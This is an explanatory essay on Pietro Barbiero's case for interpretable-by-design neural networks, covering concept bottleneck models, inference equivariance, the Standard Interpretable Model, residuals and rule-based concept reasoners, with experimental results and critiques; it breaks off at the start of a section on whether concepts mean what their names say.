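# Pietro Barbiero's case for interpretable-by-design networks over post-hoc explanation

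## What Barbiero argues and what he means by an interpretable model

Pietro Barbiero is a computer scientist at IBM Research in Switzerland who designs neural networks whose reasoning people can follow. He was born in Turin and studied computer science and mathematics before doing doctoral research at Cambridge on neural-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules, according to Eddington's *Pietro Barbiero*, a profile from his last year there. He and a frequent co-author, Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga of Oxford, have taught their approach at a 2025 summer school on neural-symbolic AI (*Foundations of Interpretable Models*) and in a tutorial at the 2026 AAAI conference (*Foundations of Interpretable Deep Learning*).

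Most neural networks are opaque models, or black boxes, because they turn inputs into outputs through too many parameters and non-linear steps for people to follow readily. Barbiero told Eddington that such models may be accurate but are "not yet worthy of human trust". He and Espinosa Zarlenga also remind their students that the EU's AI Act of 2024 entitles people affected by certain high-risk systems to a meaningful explanation of the decision.

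The usual remedy is post-hoc explanation, which explains a trained model's behaviour without changing how the model computes. One common method scores each pixel of an image by its influence on the answer. Another fits a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the opaque one. Mechanistic interpretability studies a trained network's features and circuits to work out how it computes its outputs. Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga also count it as post-hoc.

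Barbiero's own work starts from a different design, the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. A concept is a property that people can name and recognise in examples, such as "round" or "red". In a CBM, a concept encoder predicts the concepts from the input, and a label predictor, often a weighted sum, predicts the answer from those concepts alone.

A CBM that sorts photographs of fruit might have a label predictor that computes 2 × round + 1 × red − 2 and answers "apple" when the total is above zero. For an apple half in shadow, the encoder outputs round = 0.2 and red = 0.9, so the total is −0.7 and the answer is "not an apple". If a person looks at the photograph and changes round to 1, the total becomes 0.9 and the answer changes to "apple". This is a concept intervention, and it needs no retraining.

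To train a CBM, developers need concept labels for every training example. They can train the encoder and the label predictor separately, train the encoder first and then the label predictor on its outputs, or train both together on a weighted sum of the concept error and the task error. The design assumes that the input is enough to predict each concept and that the concepts are enough to predict the answer. When the concepts are not enough, accuracy drops, so later models represent a concept by a vector (a concept embedding) or let other information reach the answer by a side path (a residual).

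Barbiero and his co-authors make their case across several papers. Reconstructed as three premises and a conclusion, it runs like this:

1. An explanation fitted after training need not describe the computation that produced the answer.
2. If a model's answers depend only on concepts it shares with the user, combined in ways the user can follow, then the user can understand and correct it.
3. Building a model this way need not cost accuracy.
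4. So developers should build interpretability in, instead of adding explanations afterwards.

Cynthia Rudin argued for much the same conclusion in 2019. The newer papers mainly add a definition of "interpretable" precise enough to build models from, and the premise about shared concepts depends heavily on that definition.

### Inference equivariance

Earlier definitions of interpretability were informal. Been Kim and colleagues wrote in 2016 that a method is interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results, and Tim Miller in 2019 tied interpretability to how well an observer can grasp why a decision came out as it did. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (August 2025), the paper behind the summer-school course, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues object that nobody can work out how to design a model from such definitions. They propose *inference equivariance*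 instead, under which a model is interpretable to a user if the model's inference and the user's own inference give matching answers once translated into the same terms.

Their running example is a function $m$ that takes two binary features of an object, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and returns a binary output $Y$. At the start nobody knows what the variables stand for. The objects are coloured digits:

| Object | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $Y$ |
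|---|---|---|---|
| a red zero | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a zero of another colour | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a one, not red | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each variable is paired with a word: $X_1$ with "one", $X_2$ with "red" and $Y$ with "even". There are two ways to work out whether the zero that is not red is even. The first is to run the function on (0, 0), which gives $Y = 1$, and translate that as "even: yes". The second is to translate the features first, which gives "one: no, red: no", and leave the parity to a person. The person reasons that the digit must be a zero and that zero is even, so the second way also gives "even: yes".

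The paper draws this as a square. The top edge is the model's inference, from features to output. The bottom edge is the user's inference, from translated features to a translated answer. The two vertical edges are the translation $\tau$. Writing $h$ for the user's inference, the definition demands that both routes from the top left corner to the bottom right corner agree:

$$\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x)) \quad \text{for every possible input } x.$$

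Barbiero and colleagues accept two consequences of this definition. Interpretability comes in degrees, since the two routes may agree on some inputs and not on others. And *any* function is interpretable in principle, because the definition requires only that some translation and some user make the routes agree. A user who had memorised the function's entire table of inputs and outputs would meet this requirement. So the definition does not separate opaque models from interpretable ones until one specifies which translations and users are realistic, and most of the later theory is about specifying them.

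Checking the definition is also hopeless if done naively. Agreement on the training examples does not guarantee agreement on new ones, so a full check has to cover every possible input. A black-and-white image of just 10 by 10 pixels has $2^{100}$ possible versions, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. At a billion checks a second that would take some 40 trillion years. (The paper says this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. It doesn't, by about fifty orders of magnitude, though a 17 by 17 image would get there. The practical point survives.)

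Concepts make the check smaller. Suppose a short list of concepts $C$ keeps everything in the input $X$ that matters for the answer $Y$, so that $X$ adds no information about $Y$ once $C$ is known. Then one can split the model into an encoder from $X$ to $C$ and a predictor from $C$ to $Y$, and check only the predictor. With $K$ binary concepts the table has $2^K$ rows, so 20 concepts mean about a million rows, which a computer can go through in moments. Each check also applies to more inputs. In the digit example, three comparisons (the model's "one", "red" and "even" against the user's) cover every image with the same concept values, whereas a comparison of pixels covers only identical images.

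This saving depends on two assumptions. First, the concepts must keep all the information the task needs. They often don't, and the dispute over accuracy begins there. Second, the translation must be sound, meaning that the model's "red" and the user's "red" apply to the same objects. Confirming that the encoder assigns "red" to the right images would require checking all $2^{100}$ of them, so the infeasible check has moved from the predictor to the encoder, and nobody does it in full there either. In practice, as the paper says, developers look for a sound translation by training the model's concepts to match reference labels, which provides evidence only from samples.

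Answers can match even when concepts are mixed up. In one of the paper's examples, the model's concepts have Latin names, but "unum" (one) is active on zeros and "nulla" is active on ones. Translating "unum" as "zero" and "nulla" as "one" makes the square commute, with every parity verdict correct, but anyone who took the concept names at face value would be misled. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. The answers alone can't rule this out, so Barbiero and colleagues require a separate alignment step, usually training on human concept labels.

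The same square shows their objection to post-hoc explanation. With a surrogate between the model and the user, there are two squares to check, one for whether the surrogate matches the model and one for whether the user's understanding matches the surrogate. A user who understands the surrogate perfectly has learned nothing reliable about the model until someone has verified that the surrogate matches it. This supports the first premise in the modest form given above, "need not describe", but it does not show that a surrogate which has passed that check would mislead anyone.

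### The Standard Interpretable Model

Five months later, in January 2026, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues no longer treated inference equivariance as the whole definition. They wrote in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) that being able to predict a model's output is "essential (but not enough)", since someone can do so without understanding how the model behaves internally. They listed four *symmetries*, which are properties that stay the same under some transformation. By June 2026 a larger group had reorganised these into three, each derived from a stated premise. Their theory, since revised, is called the Standard Interpretable Model (SIM). Despite its name, SIM is not a network; Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) present it in *The Standard Interpretable Model* as a procedure for deriving interpretable models.

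The SIM starts from a user who has a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way of scoring how far each concept applies to an object, and limited time and computing power. The authors adopt three premises for this user: each concept means the same thing in the model as it does to the user, the answer changes only if a concept changes, and the model combines concepts in a form the user can handle.

**Agreement on concepts.** A single score is meaningless on its own. That an apple has "size 1.3" says nothing without units. What carries meaning is how the score moves. If enlarging the apple raises the user's size score, it must raise the model's size score as well, by whatever amount. Let $z$ be the model's input (the picture of the apple, say), $c_w(z)$ the model's score for concept $w$, and $g_w$ any transformation that raises the user's score for $w$. The symmetry requires

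$$c_w(g_w.z) = \rho(c_w(z)), \quad \text{where } \rho(s) > s \text{ for every } s.$$

The map $\rho$ stands for some increase. Any two apples in a dataset that the user ranks by size can serve as an apple and its enlarged version, so ranked examples are enough to test for violations.

**Dependence on concepts alone.** Turn the apple upside down. It is no less round and no smaller, so if "round" and "size" are the only concepts, the verdict "apple" must not change. For a model $f$ with concept scores $c$, the condition is

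$$f(g_c.z) = f(z) \quad \text{whenever } c(g_c.z) = c(z).$$

The authors measure this by comparing gradients, which describe how the output and the concept scores respond to tiny changes in the input. If a tiny change alters the output but none of the concept scores, something other than the concepts is influencing the answer. The score is 0 when the concepts account for all of the output's response to such changes and 1 when they account for none of it.

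**A form the user can handle.** Writing down every function that a person can reason about would be difficult, so the SIM describes a family of functions by the transformations that leave its members unchanged. Write $f_u(c)$ for the output as a function of the concepts, with everything else about the input, $u$, held constant. The condition is

$$(g_f.f_u)(c) = f_u(c)$$

for every transformation $g_f$ in the set that defines the family. For a user who thinks in straight lines, the transformation replaces the function's value at $c$ with the average of its values a step $\delta$ to either side. Say the apple score depends on size. If it is simply $c$, the average of $c+\delta$ and $c-\delta$ is $c$ again, and the function passes. If it is $c^2$, the average comes out at $c^2 + \delta^2$, and the function fails.

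Both conditions are needed. If colour is not among the concepts, the straight-line requirement alone would allow one line for red apples and a different line for green ones, because each is straight in size. The requirement that only concepts matter rules this out, because changing the colour would change the answer without changing any concept.

Developers can impose all this on a network in two ways. One is to add penalties for violations to the training loss, the quantity that training minimises. That works with any architecture, but it only encourages the symmetries. In the authors' controlled experiments, symmetries imposed through the loss held approximately, and only on data like the training data. The other way is to build the condition into the architecture so that no setting of the weights can break it. A CBM does this for dependence on concepts because its label predictor receives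 only concept scores, so $f(z) = f(c_1(z), \ldots, c_l(z))$ for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. A linear label predictor likewise guarantees the straight-line form.

Agreement on concepts is the hardest symmetry to guarantee. Barbiero and colleagues derive an architecture for it that scores a concept linearly, along a direction computed from pairs of examples the user has ranked. The formula orders those pairs correctly if they meet certain conditions on how they relate to one another, but it can't guarantee the order of examples that nobody ranked. In their survey of existing methods, they find none that builds this symmetry into the architecture, and they call doing so efficiently at scale an open question. The guarantees are therefore strongest for what the model does with its concepts and weakest for whether those concepts mean what the user thinks they mean. This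 is a problem for the premise that people can understand and correct such models, because a person who intervenes on "round" needs the model's concept to match their own.

### Who decides whether a model is interpretable?

On this account, a model is interpretable only relative to a particular user. The January paper gives the example of a model that computes "exactly one of these two concepts is present", which no straight-line rule can reproduce. The model is interpretable for a researcher who can also reason with a bent line, and so can simulate it, but not for a student who reasons only with straight lines. The machine-learning textbook author Kevin Murphy wrote in 2023 that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will. Barbiero and colleagues reply that the definition can be universal if it includes the user as a variable.

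The SIM paper argues that much of this definition doesn't call for user studies, because once someone has fixed the premises, how far a model satisfies them is a mathematical fact that proof or measurement can settle. User studies are for choices outside the mathematics, such as which premises to adopt and how to display the model's behaviour to people.

Two much-cited papers support a different view. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim argued in 2017 that researchers must make claims of interpretability operational and match each claim to a suitable level of evaluation. Zachary Lipton argued in 2018 that "interpretability" lumps together distinct goals, including whether a person can simulate the whole model and whether each part makes sense separately, and that these goals can compete. If Lipton is right, a single formal verdict may hide a trade-off between things users want. Barbiero and colleagues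 answer that Doshi-Velez and Kim never supplied a directly testable formal definition. They also say that the SIM treats several of Lipton's goals as core parts of interpretability, and that its requirement of a manageable form covers both simulation and decomposition.

That reply is only partly convincing. The separation is sound, since checking whether a function is linear doesn't require a user study. But the formulas depend on the user's concept scores, which the model has to follow, and on the family of functions that the user can handle, and both are facts about people. A weighted sum of a thousand concepts meets the straight-line condition as easily as a weighted sum of three, although the authors say that no human can meaningfully process a rule with a thousand conditions. They can add a condition that the output ignore most concepts, but finding out how many a doctor or a loan officer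 can keep track of still requires testing doctors and loan officers. The SIM paper allows for this, since it lists "a human can correctly predict this model's behaviour on unseen inputs" among the claims that a user study could refute. That claim is close to the one the August 2025 definition began with, and it is the one a buyer of such a system would care about. A formal check can establish that a model meets a specification of the user, but Doshi-Velez and Kim's demand still applies to whether that specification fits the user, which is an empirical question.

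The authors also concede that their premises may not be exhaustive and that interpretability may need further symmetries. The list went from four symmetries to three within five months, which suggests that it is not settled. The authors compare the SIM to geometry, where different postulates give different but consistent systems. The comparison is fair, but it means that the mathematics can show what follows from the premises but not whether they are the right ones.

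Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), outside researchers who study the internals of language models, criticise the January version in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They object that it leaves unclear how a broken symmetry leads to a concrete failure of an existing method. The June paper partly answers this objection. It reports an experiment that used copies of a handwritten digit, each with more red than the last, and asked vision-language models which of two copies was redder. The models often got the order wrong, and for two models the answer could depend on which image came first. Developers use such models to label concepts automatically, so this violation of the agreement symmetry directly produces bad training labels.

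Joshi and colleagues also warn of a streetlight effect, in which researchers who look only for structure that fits human concepts may overlook other structure that affects behaviour. This is a serious worry for anyone auditing an existing network. It is less serious for a model that computes its output only from named concepts, provided that the concept scores don't carry hidden extra information (a problem known as leakage). But a related problem remains, because a model restricted to human concepts can't use structure that people have no words for, even when the task depends on it.

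## Does interpretability have to cost accuracy?

Information theory puts a limit on how accurate a plain CBM can be when its concepts leave out something that matters for the answer. The mutual information $I(Y;Z)$ is the number of bits by which knowing the input $Z$ reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$. A CBM computes its concepts $C$ from $Z$, and a computation can't create information about $Y$ that $Z$ lacked, so

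$$I(Y;C) \le I(Y;Z).$$

Suppose the label is "round and red", half of all objects are round, half are red, and the two properties are independent. A quarter of the objects then have the label, which makes the uncertainty about it 0.81 bits. An opaque network that sees the picture can remove all of that. Now give a CBM only the concept "round". If the object isn't round, the answer is certainly no. If it is round, the answer turns on a colour that the label predictor can't see, so one full bit of uncertainty remains, and this happens half the time. The concept therefore carries 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits, and no label predictor can exceed 75% accuracy. (Always answering "no" also scores 75%, so in this case the 0.31 bits don't buy a single extra correct answer.)

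A CBM can also lose accuracy because its label predictor is too simple, as a weighted sum is for the rule "exactly one of these two concepts is present", even though the concepts determine the answer completely. Barbiero and colleagues put both losses into one chain in the SIM paper, writing $\hat{Y}$ for the best prediction in a form the user can handle:

$$I(Y;\hat{Y}) \le I(Y;C) \le I(Y;Z).$$

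So when they call the trade-off "an artefact of model design", they mean that a model can use more than its concepts, not that a model limited to its concepts will always be as accurate as an opaque one. The dispute is over whether a model that uses more than its concepts is still interpretable.

### Concept embeddings

An earlier attempt came from Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, who replaced each concept's single score with a vector. For every concept $i$, their network computes two vectors from the input: $c_i^+$ for the case where the concept is present and $c_i^-$ for the case where it is absent. A scoring function reads both and outputs a probability $p_i$ that the concept is present, which training pushes towards the human label. The model then mixes the two vectors,

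$$c_i = p_i\,c_i^+ + (1-p_i)\,c_i^-,$$

joins the mixed vectors of all the concepts end to end, and passes them to a linear label predictor. To intervene, a person sets $p_i$ to 1 or 0. If the model gave "round" a probability of 0.1 and the object is round, the correction replaces $0.1\,c^+ + 0.9\,c^-$ with $c^+$. The training procedure made such corrections at random, with probability 0.25 for each concept, so that the label predictor would respond to them later.

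The researchers tested the design on three synthetic tasks and two sets of photographs. In XOR, the label is true when exactly one of two concepts is true. In Trigonometry, the concepts are the signs of three hidden numbers, and the label is whether two of them have a positive sum. In Dot, the concepts are whether each of two hidden vectors points the same way as a reference vector, and the label is whether the two point the same way as each other. CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 concepts. For CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrity faces, the researchers combined eight attributes into 256 classes but supplied only six of the attributes as concepts, so knowing all six still leaves four possible classes.

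They compared concept embeddings with an opaque network of the same capacity and with three kinds of CBM. A Boolean CBM rounds each concept score to 0 or 1, a fuzzy CBM leaves it as a value between 0 and 1, and a hybrid CBM adds unlabelled neurons next to the concept scores. The table gives the mean test accuracy, in per cent, over five training runs.

| Task | Opaque | Boolean CBM | Fuzzy CBM | Hybrid CBM | Concept embeddings |
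|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 99.3 | 51.3 | 51.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Trigonometry | 98.5 | 77.8 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Dot | 97.6 | 48.0 | 48.2 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| CUB (birds) | 73.4 | 67.1 | 73.0 | 70.7 | 77.1 |
| CelebA (faces) | 26.8 | 24.2 | 25.1 | 30.2 | 30.6 |

Concept embeddings came within half a percentage point of the opaque network's accuracy on the synthetic tasks and beat it by almost four points on both sets of photographs. The plain CBMs did no better than chance on XOR and Dot. On XOR the concepts are complete, so the whole loss comes from the linear label predictor. On Dot the loss comes from both the incomplete concepts and the linear predictor, since the best rule on the two concepts would reach only 75% and isn't linear.

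Plain CBMs did better on the bird dataset. With 112 concepts that describe the species well, the fuzzy CBM finished within half a point of the opaque network. Some of this accuracy may come from leakage, because a score between 0 and 1 can convey more than whether the concept is present. In the trigonometry task, for example, a soft score can reveal how far above zero a number is as well as its sign. The fuzzy CBM beat the Boolean one by 20 points on that task and by six on the birds.

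The researchers then corrected randomly chosen concepts on the test images. The hybrid CBM's accuracy hardly changed, so its unlabelled neurons had made it more accurate but harder to control by correcting concepts. Concept embeddings responded strongly to corrections, and on the faces they outperformed the plain CBMs even after many corrections. On the birds, fuzzy CBMs tended to gain more than concept embeddings from correct interventions, but also lost accuracy faster when the interventions were wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues concluded that their model was "the first concept-based model which does not need to compromise" between accuracy, interpretability and intervention.

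### What else the vectors carry

An obvious objection is that the extra accuracy comes through a residual. In the earlier example, the label is "round and red" and "round" is the only concept. Suppose one coordinate of the vector $c^+$ for "round" is 1 when the picture is red and 0 when it isn't, and the same coordinate of $c^-$ is always 0. The label predictor can use that coordinate to reach 100% accuracy, but a user who looks at the concept scores sees "round = 1" for both a red apple and a green one and can't tell why the model gave them different answers.

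Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues defended their model by contrasting it with a hybrid CBM, whose extra neurons are unsupervised. They argued that because concept labels supervise every vector in their model, everything the label predictor receives passes through a concept. But this supervision only ensures that the scoring function can recover the concept from the vectors, and doesn't keep other information out of them.

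Several of their own results suggest that other information did get into the concept vectors. When they trained on the birds with only 28 of the 112 concepts, accuracy was 76.8%, against 77.1% with all of them. If the predictions had depended only on the named concepts, removing three quarters of them should have lowered accuracy more. A simple linear model could also predict the 84 missing concepts from the vectors for those 28 with 94.3% accuracy. The researchers took this as a sign of rich, meaningful representations, which is fair, but it also means that the vectors for some concepts carried information about others. The "has white wings" vectors for photographs of the same species also lay close together.

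They also devised a concept alignment score, which measures whether examples with similar vectors share the same concept label. Concept embeddings scored 86.1 on the bird dataset, against 80.8 for the fuzzy CBM. But the opaque network, which was trained without concept labels, scored 82.1. The researchers suggest that many bird concepts occur only in particular species, so a network that separates species will separate those concepts too. That explanation is plausible, and it makes the score weak evidence of interpretability on this dataset.

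Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measured the reliance on residuals directly. The criticism comes from close to home, since Giuseppe Marra is also a co-author of both the concept embedding paper and the SIM paper. Their method runs each model in two modes. In the default mode the model works as usual. In the bottleneck mode it replaces the residual's content with something that doesn't depend on the input, such as an average over the training data, so that only the concepts can distinguish one input from another. The *sidechannel independence score* is the share of inputs on which the two modes give the same answer:

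$$\text{SIS} = P(y_x = \bar{y}_x),$$

where $y_x$ is the default answer for input $x$ and $\bar{y}_x$ the bottleneck answer. A score of 60% means that removing the residual changes four answers in ten. (On 1,000 test examples their error formula gives a margin of about four points at 95% confidence, not the two they print.) Some of the disagreement could arise because the label predictor receives combinations of concepts and residual that it never met in training, so a low score may slightly overstate the reliance.

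They tested five designs, including concept embeddings with a neural network as label predictor, on CelebA and on a task of adding two handwritten digits. The models they trained for accuracy alone scored low, even on the addition task, where the concepts are sufficient and a flexible label predictor needs no residual.

Debot and Marra then added a penalty for disagreement between the two modes, and the results separate the two losses in the chain of inequalities. On the addition task, flexible label predictors could now reach high accuracy without relying on the residual. Predictors limited to linear rules could be accurate or independent of the residual, but not both, because the residual had been encoding combinations of concepts that a weighted sum can't express. One design, which learns a set of logical rules and picks one for each input, also failed at first. After the researchers changed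 how it learns its rules, it came close to perfect on both accuracy and independence from the residual. This is good evidence for Barbiero's side, since it shows that better design can remove the trade-off where the concepts are sufficient.

Missing concepts are harder to deal with, though the loss of accuracy varies. For a linear model that predicted whether a celebrity looked young, the penalty lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points (from 84.94% to 84.75%), and the largest weights moved from unnamed neurons to concepts such as grey hair. In general, developers had to choose how much accuracy to give up for greater independence. Debot and Marra also warn that a good response to interventions doesn't prove independence, since a model can use its concepts heavily and still take much of its answer from the residual.

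By 2026 Barbiero and colleagues had largely accepted the objection. Their comparison of existing methods marks concept embedding models as failing two of the three symmetries, dependence on concepts alone and a form the user can handle. The failure on dependence follows from the apple example. The failure on form arises because the network computes the vectors from the same picture as the score $p_i$. If a person changes $p_i$ by hand and the vectors stay fixed, the response of a linear label predictor is linear. But when the object itself becomes rounder, the vectors change too, and the response can be nonlinear.

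### An isolated and consistent residual

The SIM paper keeps the residual but restricts how it interacts with the concepts. The simplest version adds two scores:

$$f(z) = F(c(z);\theta) + r(z;\phi).$$

Here $F$ is the concept-only part, with weights $\theta$, and $r$ is the residual, with weights $\phi$.

**Isolation** means that the residual can't affect how the concept-only part learns. Suppose texture gives apples away more easily than roundness does. If developers train both parts on the error of the sum, the residual soon gets the apples right from their texture, little error is left to learn from, and the concept-only part stops improving. Barbiero and colleagues therefore train the concept-only part on its own loss, $\mathcal{L}(F(c(z);\theta), y)$, and the residual on

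$$\mathcal{L}\big(\text{sg}[F(c(z);\theta)] + r(z;\phi),\; y\big).$$

The stop-gradient operator, sg, passes the value of $F$ forward but blocks the training signal from flowing back. The residual learns to fill in what the concepts miss, while $\theta$ receives the same updates it would have received without the residual. Switching the residual off later therefore leaves the model that training on concepts alone would have produced. The authors say an earlier design, the post-hoc CBM of Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues, has the same property because its developers fit the residual after the concept-only part.

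**Consistency** means that an intervention shifts the whole model's score by as much as it shifts the concept-only score. In the fruit classifier, correcting "round" from 0.2 to 1 raised the score by 1.6, so with a residual added it must raise the full score by 1.6 too. Writing $c'$ for the corrected concepts,

$$f(c', z) - f(c, z) = F(c') - F(c).$$

A residual that depends only on the input meets this condition automatically, because correcting a concept by hand doesn't change the input. If the residual also depended on the concept scores, it could cancel the correction, which would violate the condition.

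### The test on language models

Barbiero and colleagues tested this by training five small language models from scratch on text based on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. All five used the GPT-2 architecture with four layers and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. The four interpretable models first predicted 623 automatically extracted concepts, then used a linear map to predict the next token from them. During training, the map received the reference concept labels instead of the predicted ones, to keep extra information out of the concept scores.

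| Model | Residual | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque | no concepts, so no residual | 4.21 million |
| Plain CBM | none | 4.92 million |
| Concept residual model | unconstrained | 9.78 million |
| Steerling-like model (after a concept-based model by the company Guide Labs) | training encourages isolation and consistency | 6.07 million |
| ICRM (the SIM design) | architecture guarantees isolation, training encourages consistency | 6.02 million |

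The authors compared the models by perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. The plain CBM's perplexity was more than ten times the opaque model's. This shortfall of at least 3.3 bits per token roughly indicates how much 623 concepts and a linear map leave out. Adding a residual closed most of the gap, bringing the concept residual model and the Steerling-like model "within a small factor" of the opaque one.

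This result is weaker than the abstract suggests. The authors write there that their language models "match the performance of equivalent opaque LMs" without compromising interpretability, but in the results section they report closing "most of the perplexity gap". "Equivalent" is also generous, since the ICRM has 43% more parameters than the opaque model. They say they weren't aiming for record performance, and at this scale the experiment is best read as showing that the design works at all.

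The results were better for interventions, measured by how much changing the concepts altered next-token probabilities. The ICRM kept most of the plain CBM's response and responded about twice as strongly as the model with an unconstrained residual. Its response was the same with the residual on or off. Switching on a group of related concepts more than doubled the probability of the tokens associated with that group, as it did in the plain CBM. This is progress over the hybrid CBMs of 2022, which hardly reacted to corrections.

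The full ICRM breaks a condition in the SIM's own definition of interpretability, that a model's answers depend on concepts alone. Barbiero and colleagues mark the ICRM as satisfying this condition, yet they write elsewhere in the paper that most models with a residual break it. Two inputs with identical concept scores can get different answers from the ICRM because $r(z)$ can differ. Isolation doesn't change this, because it governs how the parts learn, and the finished model still uses $r(z)$. The mark is therefore correct only for the concept-only part $F$, not for the full model $f$. With the residual off, perplexity returns to the range of the plain CBM, as isolation implies. So the model contains an accurate predictor and an interpretable one, but they are different functions, and the accurate one gets most of its advantage from the residual, which nobody can interpret.

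The separation is still useful because a user can compare $F$ and $r$ to see when the residual determined the answer, which concept embeddings don't allow.

Consistency guarantees the size of the shift an intervention causes, but not that the prediction will change. Suppose the fruit classifier has a residual of −3 for the half-shadowed apple. Correcting "round" raises the concept-only score from −0.7 to 0.9, which means "apple". The full score also rises by 1.6, from −3.7 to −2.1, so the intervention is perfectly consistent, but the model still predicts "not an apple". The language-model measurements also leave open whether the output changes, since a small probability can double and still be small.

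This resistance to correction is sometimes useful, because people make mistaken corrections too. A user who is sure of the correction can switch off the residual and use the concept-only answer, but must then accept concept-only accuracy for that decision. In the language experiment, concept-only predictions had more than ten times the perplexity.

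## Can people understand and correct a model that reasons with concepts?

The label predictors in the previous section were mostly weighted sums, but Barbiero's neural-symbolic work uses logical rules. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR), which uses concept embeddings to build a rule and then applies the rule to the plain concept scores.

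For each concept, two small networks take the embedding as input. One outputs a relevance $r$, which is 1 if the concept matters for the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The other outputs a role $q$, which is 1 if the concept should be true and 0 if it should be false. Both can take values in between. Together these outputs form a rule.

In the paper's example, the networks write the rule "yellow and not round" for "banana" and mark "soft" as irrelevant. Suppose an object scores 0.9 for yellow and 0.1 for round. The experiments used Gödel logic, in which "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts a value from 1. A concept with score $c$ and role $q$ contributes

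$$\ell = \min\{\max(1-q,\,c),\ \max(1-c,\,q)\},$$

and the answer is the smallest value of $\max(1-r,\,\ell)$ over all the concepts. Yellow has $q = 1$, so it contributes min(0.9, 1) = 0.9. Round has $q = 0$, so it contributes min(1, 0.9) = 0.9. Soft has $r = 0$, which sets its value to 1 whatever its score, so it can't lower the result. The object is therefore a banana to degree 0.9. If a person changes round to 1 and the rule stays the same, the answer drops to 0.

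Barbiero and colleagues compared DCR with logistic regression and decision trees that used only the concept scores. DCR's ROC-AUC, a measure of how reliably a model ranks positive examples above negative ones, was up to about 25% higher. The gain was largest on the Dot task and on a version of CelebA in which the training and test concepts only partly matched. Both tasks were built so that the embeddings hold information that the scores lack. DCR uses the embeddings to choose its rule, so part of the gain came from information outside the named concepts.

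DCR recovered known rules, which is better evidence for the design. On the task of adding two handwritten digits, it was given neither the rules nor any concept labels, yet it reached 97.4% accuracy. Four systems that were given the correct rules scored between 97.2% and 98.0%. DCR learned, for instance, that the sum is 17 when one digit is a 9 and the other an 8. It also recovered all four rules of XOR, where one apparent mistake turned out to be a wrong label in the data.

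The weakness is that an opaque network generates a new rule for every input. For a yellow object that isn't round, it can generate "yellow and not round", which gives "yes", or "yellow and round", which gives "no". A user can follow either rule but can't see why the network produced it. When a user corrects a score in a concept embedding model, the embedding also changes, so the networks may generate a different rule.

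Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that DCR's overall behaviour may not be directly interpretable. They approximate it by collecting the rules from all the training examples and joining them with "or", a technique from Barbiero's earlier work on logical explanations of neural networks. This gives a useful overview, but DCR can still produce a rule outside the list for a new input.

### A rulebook that people can read in advance

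A year later, a team that included Barbiero addressed this with the Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR), presented in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024). CMR learns a fixed set of rules during training, and each rule marks every concept as required, forbidden or irrelevant. For each input, a neural network called the selector picks a rule, and the model evaluates that rule on the concept scores.

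Suppose the rulebook for "apple" contains only "red and round" and "green and round". Before anyone uses the model, a checking program can prove that, whichever rule the selector picks, the model will never classify an object as an apple unless it also classifies it as round. Debot and colleagues ran such a check on CelebA and confirmed that their model would never predict wavy hair for a person it had marked as bald.

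But the rulebook doesn't settle every case. For an object that is red and round but not green, the first rule gives "yes" and the second gives "no", so the answer depends on the selector, which is opaque. With just three rules (one that is always true, one that requires every concept and one that forbids every concept), the selector can produce any answer it has learned, whatever the concepts are. Debot and colleagues prove this and concede that the selector would then be only a proxy for the answer. To discourage this, they reward rules that resemble the concept patterns of the positive examples those rules apply to.

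The table gives test accuracy in per cent, except for the birds, where the measure is ROC-AUC.

| Task | Opaque | CBM with weighted sum | Concept embeddings | DCR | CMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit addition, without concepts for 0 and 1 | 83.3 | 0.0 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 94.7 |
| CelebA (faces) | 65.3 | 49.0 | 65.4 | 35.7 | 63.2 |
| CUB (birds) | 64.1 | 50.6 | 57.0 | 50.0 | 60.1 |
| CEBaB (restaurant reviews) | 88.7 | 45.2 | 83.3 | 67.3 | 85.1 |

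CMR came within about four points of the opaque network or beat it. On CelebA, its accuracy stayed high no matter how many concepts the researchers removed. The missing information must have reached the answer through the selector, which sees the whole image and is the only other route. This fits Debot and Marra's later results for a rule-selecting design.

A rulebook lets people correct the model's reasoning as well as its concepts. In an experiment on digit addition, Debot and colleagues made the rulebook too small, and the model learned wrong rules. When they added some correct rules by hand halfway through training, the model began to use them, and the rules it had learned itself converged to correct ones. A developer can also forbid a concept from counting in favour of an answer, which could help remove a known bias.

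Later work has done more to extend what users can check than to solve the problem of the selector. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) describes a model whose rules also derive some concepts from others, so a user can verify that "black wings" rules out both "white wings" and "pigeon". *CLMN* (2025) applies a scheme like DCR's to language models, but its authors expect that a classifier using only the rules would perform badly.

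### Do the concepts mean what their names say?

All of these checks rely on the concept scores. A proof that the model never classifies a blue object as an apple is of little use if the score for "blue" measures something else.

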